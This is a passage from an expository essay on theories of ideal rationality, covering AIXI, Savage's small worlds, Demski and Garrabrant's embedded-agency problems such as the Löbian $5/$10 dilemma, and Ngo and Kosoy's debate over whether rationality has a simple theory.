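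If all approximations agreed on what to rule out, as a defender could insist, they would share an assumption about the world that goes beyond computability, and Solomonoff's method was meant to avoid any such assumption. She could also say that her real beliefs are uncomputable and that she only uses the approximation to report them. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have such beliefs, since it seems able to represent and act on only a computable prior.

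Neth's dilemma doesn't apply to ordinary Bayesians, because they never claimed that one prior suits everyone. It doesn't apply to the informed planner either. Two planners in the same environment start with the same true probabilities, so their beliefs don't need to converge.

### Small worlds and large ones

Savage had already limited his theory of rational choice to what he called small worlds, a limit that AIXI was meant to overcome. His cook with the sixth egg is in a small world because she can list everything that matters. The egg is good or rotten, and she can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first or throw it away. Savage compared this kind of choice to the proverb "look before you leap", which tells us to think through every consequence in advance. Following it to the letter would mean choosing one plan for our entire lives. Savage thought this ridiculous, and admitted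 that nobody could plan even a picnic that way.

Outside a small world, people meet possibilities they had not thought of. A print-shop owner who has considered only whether her press is sound or worn may find that her customers have all bought printers of their own. She can use Bayes' rule to shift probability among the hypotheses she has already considered, but not to come up with new ones.

AIXI never has to add an environment to its list, because the list contains every computable one from the start. To that extent it escapes Savage's restriction, but only by treating the whole world as a small world, whose possibilities it can list in advance. Nobody else can do that, and Putnam's proof shows that any computable learner that tries will leave something out. AIXI's list also omits uncomputable environments, including those that contain another AIXI.

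In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss what happens when the true environment is not on AIXI's list of hypotheses. AIXI would still predict nearly as well as any computable forecaster, but the weights it gives its hypotheses might oscillate forever, and its estimates of hidden quantities might be badly wrong. No one has proved that it would act well.

The restriction limits the informed planner more, because its list of possible environments has only one entry. If that environment leaves out the customers' new printers, the planner will keep choosing the best press speeds for it even as the shop goes bankrupt. Someone taking out a thirty-year mortgage also has no complete list of what could happen. The problem hardly matters in a laboratory. The experimenters who built the Amsterdam bandit game decided everything that could happen in it, so both a planner and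 a Bayesian learner make sense as standards there.

### Agents that are part of their world

Demski and Garrabrant raise a more basic objection by comparing two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and touches only the controller, and he is clever enough to hold every possible game in his mind. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to understand. She is smaller than that world and can't hold a full model of it, which would have to include a full model of herself. She is also made of the same stuff as everything else, and can change, break or improve.

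AIXI is a theory of Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant object that Emmy faces problems Alexei doesn't have at all, so even a good approximation to Alexei wouldn't solve them. They don't object to AIXI being impossible to run, since a theory can be useful without being a program.

Their best example involves no ignorance about the world, so it applies to the informed planner as much as to AIXI. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. It knows everything about the situation, including its own program. The program searches for a proof of what each choice would bring and takes the better one. Now consider this statement:

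*If the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets nothing.*

If the agent proved the statement, it would take the $5, which would make the first half of the statement true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the $10, and in logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false. So a proof of the statement would make it true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb says that if we can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, we can prove the statement. With enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

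Using probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, calculating what to expect from taking the $10 requires dividing by zero. If it instead allows for a tiny chance that a cosmic ray hits its circuits and makes it take the $10, it may expect taking the $10 to go badly, because it would do so only if it were damaged.

Random exploration can also mislead. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can tell what kind of person he is. He might profit from a single random theft because the interviewer couldn't foresee it, but the interviewer would recognize a habit of stealing and not hire him. If he learned from the random theft, he could therefore wrongly conclude that habitual stealing is profitable.

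People easily take the $10, so this objection to an ideal is unusual in that people do well on a problem the theory handles badly. Hutter's planner avoids the problem only because Hutter put it outside its environment, where its actions are free inputs rather than facts it has to predict.

How much this matters depends on the decision. The printer's press has a speed control and doesn't contain a copy of her, so we lose little by treating her as Alexei when she chooses speeds. We lose more when the foreman decides whether to trust her with the till, or when she judges how tired she will be by the fifth job.

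### Whether a skilled player approximates an ideal

In an online discussion of *Embedded World-Models*, part of the same work, a commenter argued that it is misleading even to say that good reasoners approximate ideals like AIXI. He claimed that under such theories, an agent must find and follow the best of all the strategies it could carry out. But searching through all of them is not itself a practical strategy. A strong chess player will usually make the same moves as someone who consulted every possible player and gave more weight to those with better records, but she isn't following that method even approximately, because she consults only herself.

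Another commenter replied with an example from chess. The ideal program would search to the end of the game, which is infeasible, but a program that searches a limited number of moves ahead and then scores the position with a simple formula plays decently. This program looks very much like a cut-down version of the ideal.

The first commenter answered that we can describe the same ideal in many ways, and each description gives different results when we cut it short. He compared this to the many infinite series that add up to π. For instance, the first five terms of

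4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + 4/9 − …

come to about 3.34, while the first five terms of

3 + 4/(2×3×4) − 4/(4×5×6) + 4/(6×7×8) − 4/(8×9×10) + …

come to about 3.14. Both are shortened versions of π, so being a shortened version of π can't be what makes the second one good.

The point about explanation is strong. If a printer handles her press well, saying that she approximates AIXI doesn't explain her skill, because a bad printer can approximate it too. We need to know what she does instead of the impossible calculation. The chess reply works better for the informed planner, whose definition at least describes a search that a program can cut short. But many human experts seem to see the best move almost at once, so limited search doesn't fully explain their skill.

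The π example does not rule out using an unattainable ideal to diagnose failures. A third argument in the discussion was that engineers often start from an exact solution and add assumptions until they can compute it. When the system fails, those assumptions are the first things to check. Psychologists can use either agent similarly. If a player does worse than the planner, the researcher can supply the missing information, then more time, and see which one removes the difference.

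### Momentum, fitness and learning

These disputes stem from a disagreement about whether rationality has a simple theory. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls the view that it does "realism about rationality," and he doubts it. He contrasts momentum, which has a short, exact equation, with evolutionary fitness. Fitness is as important in biology as momentum is in physics, but no simple equation gives an animal's fitness from its basic traits, because fitness depends on almost everything about the animal and its surroundings. Ngo thinks human intelligence is more like fitness. He doesn't count AIXI as a simple theory of human intelligence, for the same reason that physics is not a simple theory of biology.

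He later applied the doubt more directly to standards. We can call one animal fitter than another in the same place, but "perfectly fit" may not mean anything. A camel is fit in a desert and a cod is fit in the sea, and no animal is the limit they are both approaching. Perhaps "perfectly rational" is meaningless too, even though "more rational" makes sense. If so, that is a problem for AIXI, which is meant to be the limit for all environments at once. It is less of a problem for the planner, because a fixed environment and a fixed reward have a highest achievable score, even if no person can reach it.

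Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, replies to Ngo that a general theory of rationality can be fairly simple even though the human brain is messy. There is no short formula for the coastline of Africa, but there can be a fairly simple theory of how continents form and which shapes are possible. Similarly, the brain is one particular result of a long evolutionary history, while a general theory of rationality would describe what any mind can and can't do, including minds with limited computing power. This answers Ngo's doubt about whether such a theory could exist, but it also implies that the theory would leave out most of what a psychologist wants to know about people.

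Kosoy's own proposal is to define rationality by how well an agent learns. The agent doesn't know its environment at first, and we judge it by its regret. For some class of environments, a rational agent's policy π should make

V*(μ) − V(π, μ)

small for every environment μ in the class, provided that the agent has long enough to learn. V*(μ) is what the informed planner would earn on average in that environment, and V(π, μ) is what the agent earns. No one has to be the planner. It supplies the score to compare with, and the person only has to close most of the gap in time.

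The class can't include every computable environment. Suppose an agent has to pull one of two unmarked levers, one of which permanently ends its earnings. That lever is on the left in one environment and on the right in another. Any agent has at least an even chance of pulling it in one of the two, so no agent can keep its regret small in both. Kosoy concludes that a definition of rationality has to assume something about the environment, for instance that it contains no such traps or that the agent has some warning of them.

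One objection is that people do avoid traps by thinking. For example, they know that a nuclear war would be bad without having lived through one. Kosoy answers that "learning" here means only that the agent starts out not knowing its environment, and that it may think as much as it likes. That is fair, but thinking helped in this case because people already knew a good deal about bombs and cities. The definition must supply that knowledge too, and it does so through the choice of class.

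Someone therefore has to choose the environments in which a rational agent should do well, which raises a problem like that of choosing a universal machine for AIXI. The choice of environments is easier to argue about because we can look for evidence, such as whether presses usually survive one bad run or how often a mortgage ruins somebody. We can also check how long the learning would take, since the printer can't use a standard that only guarantees her regret will be small after ten thousand years of printing.
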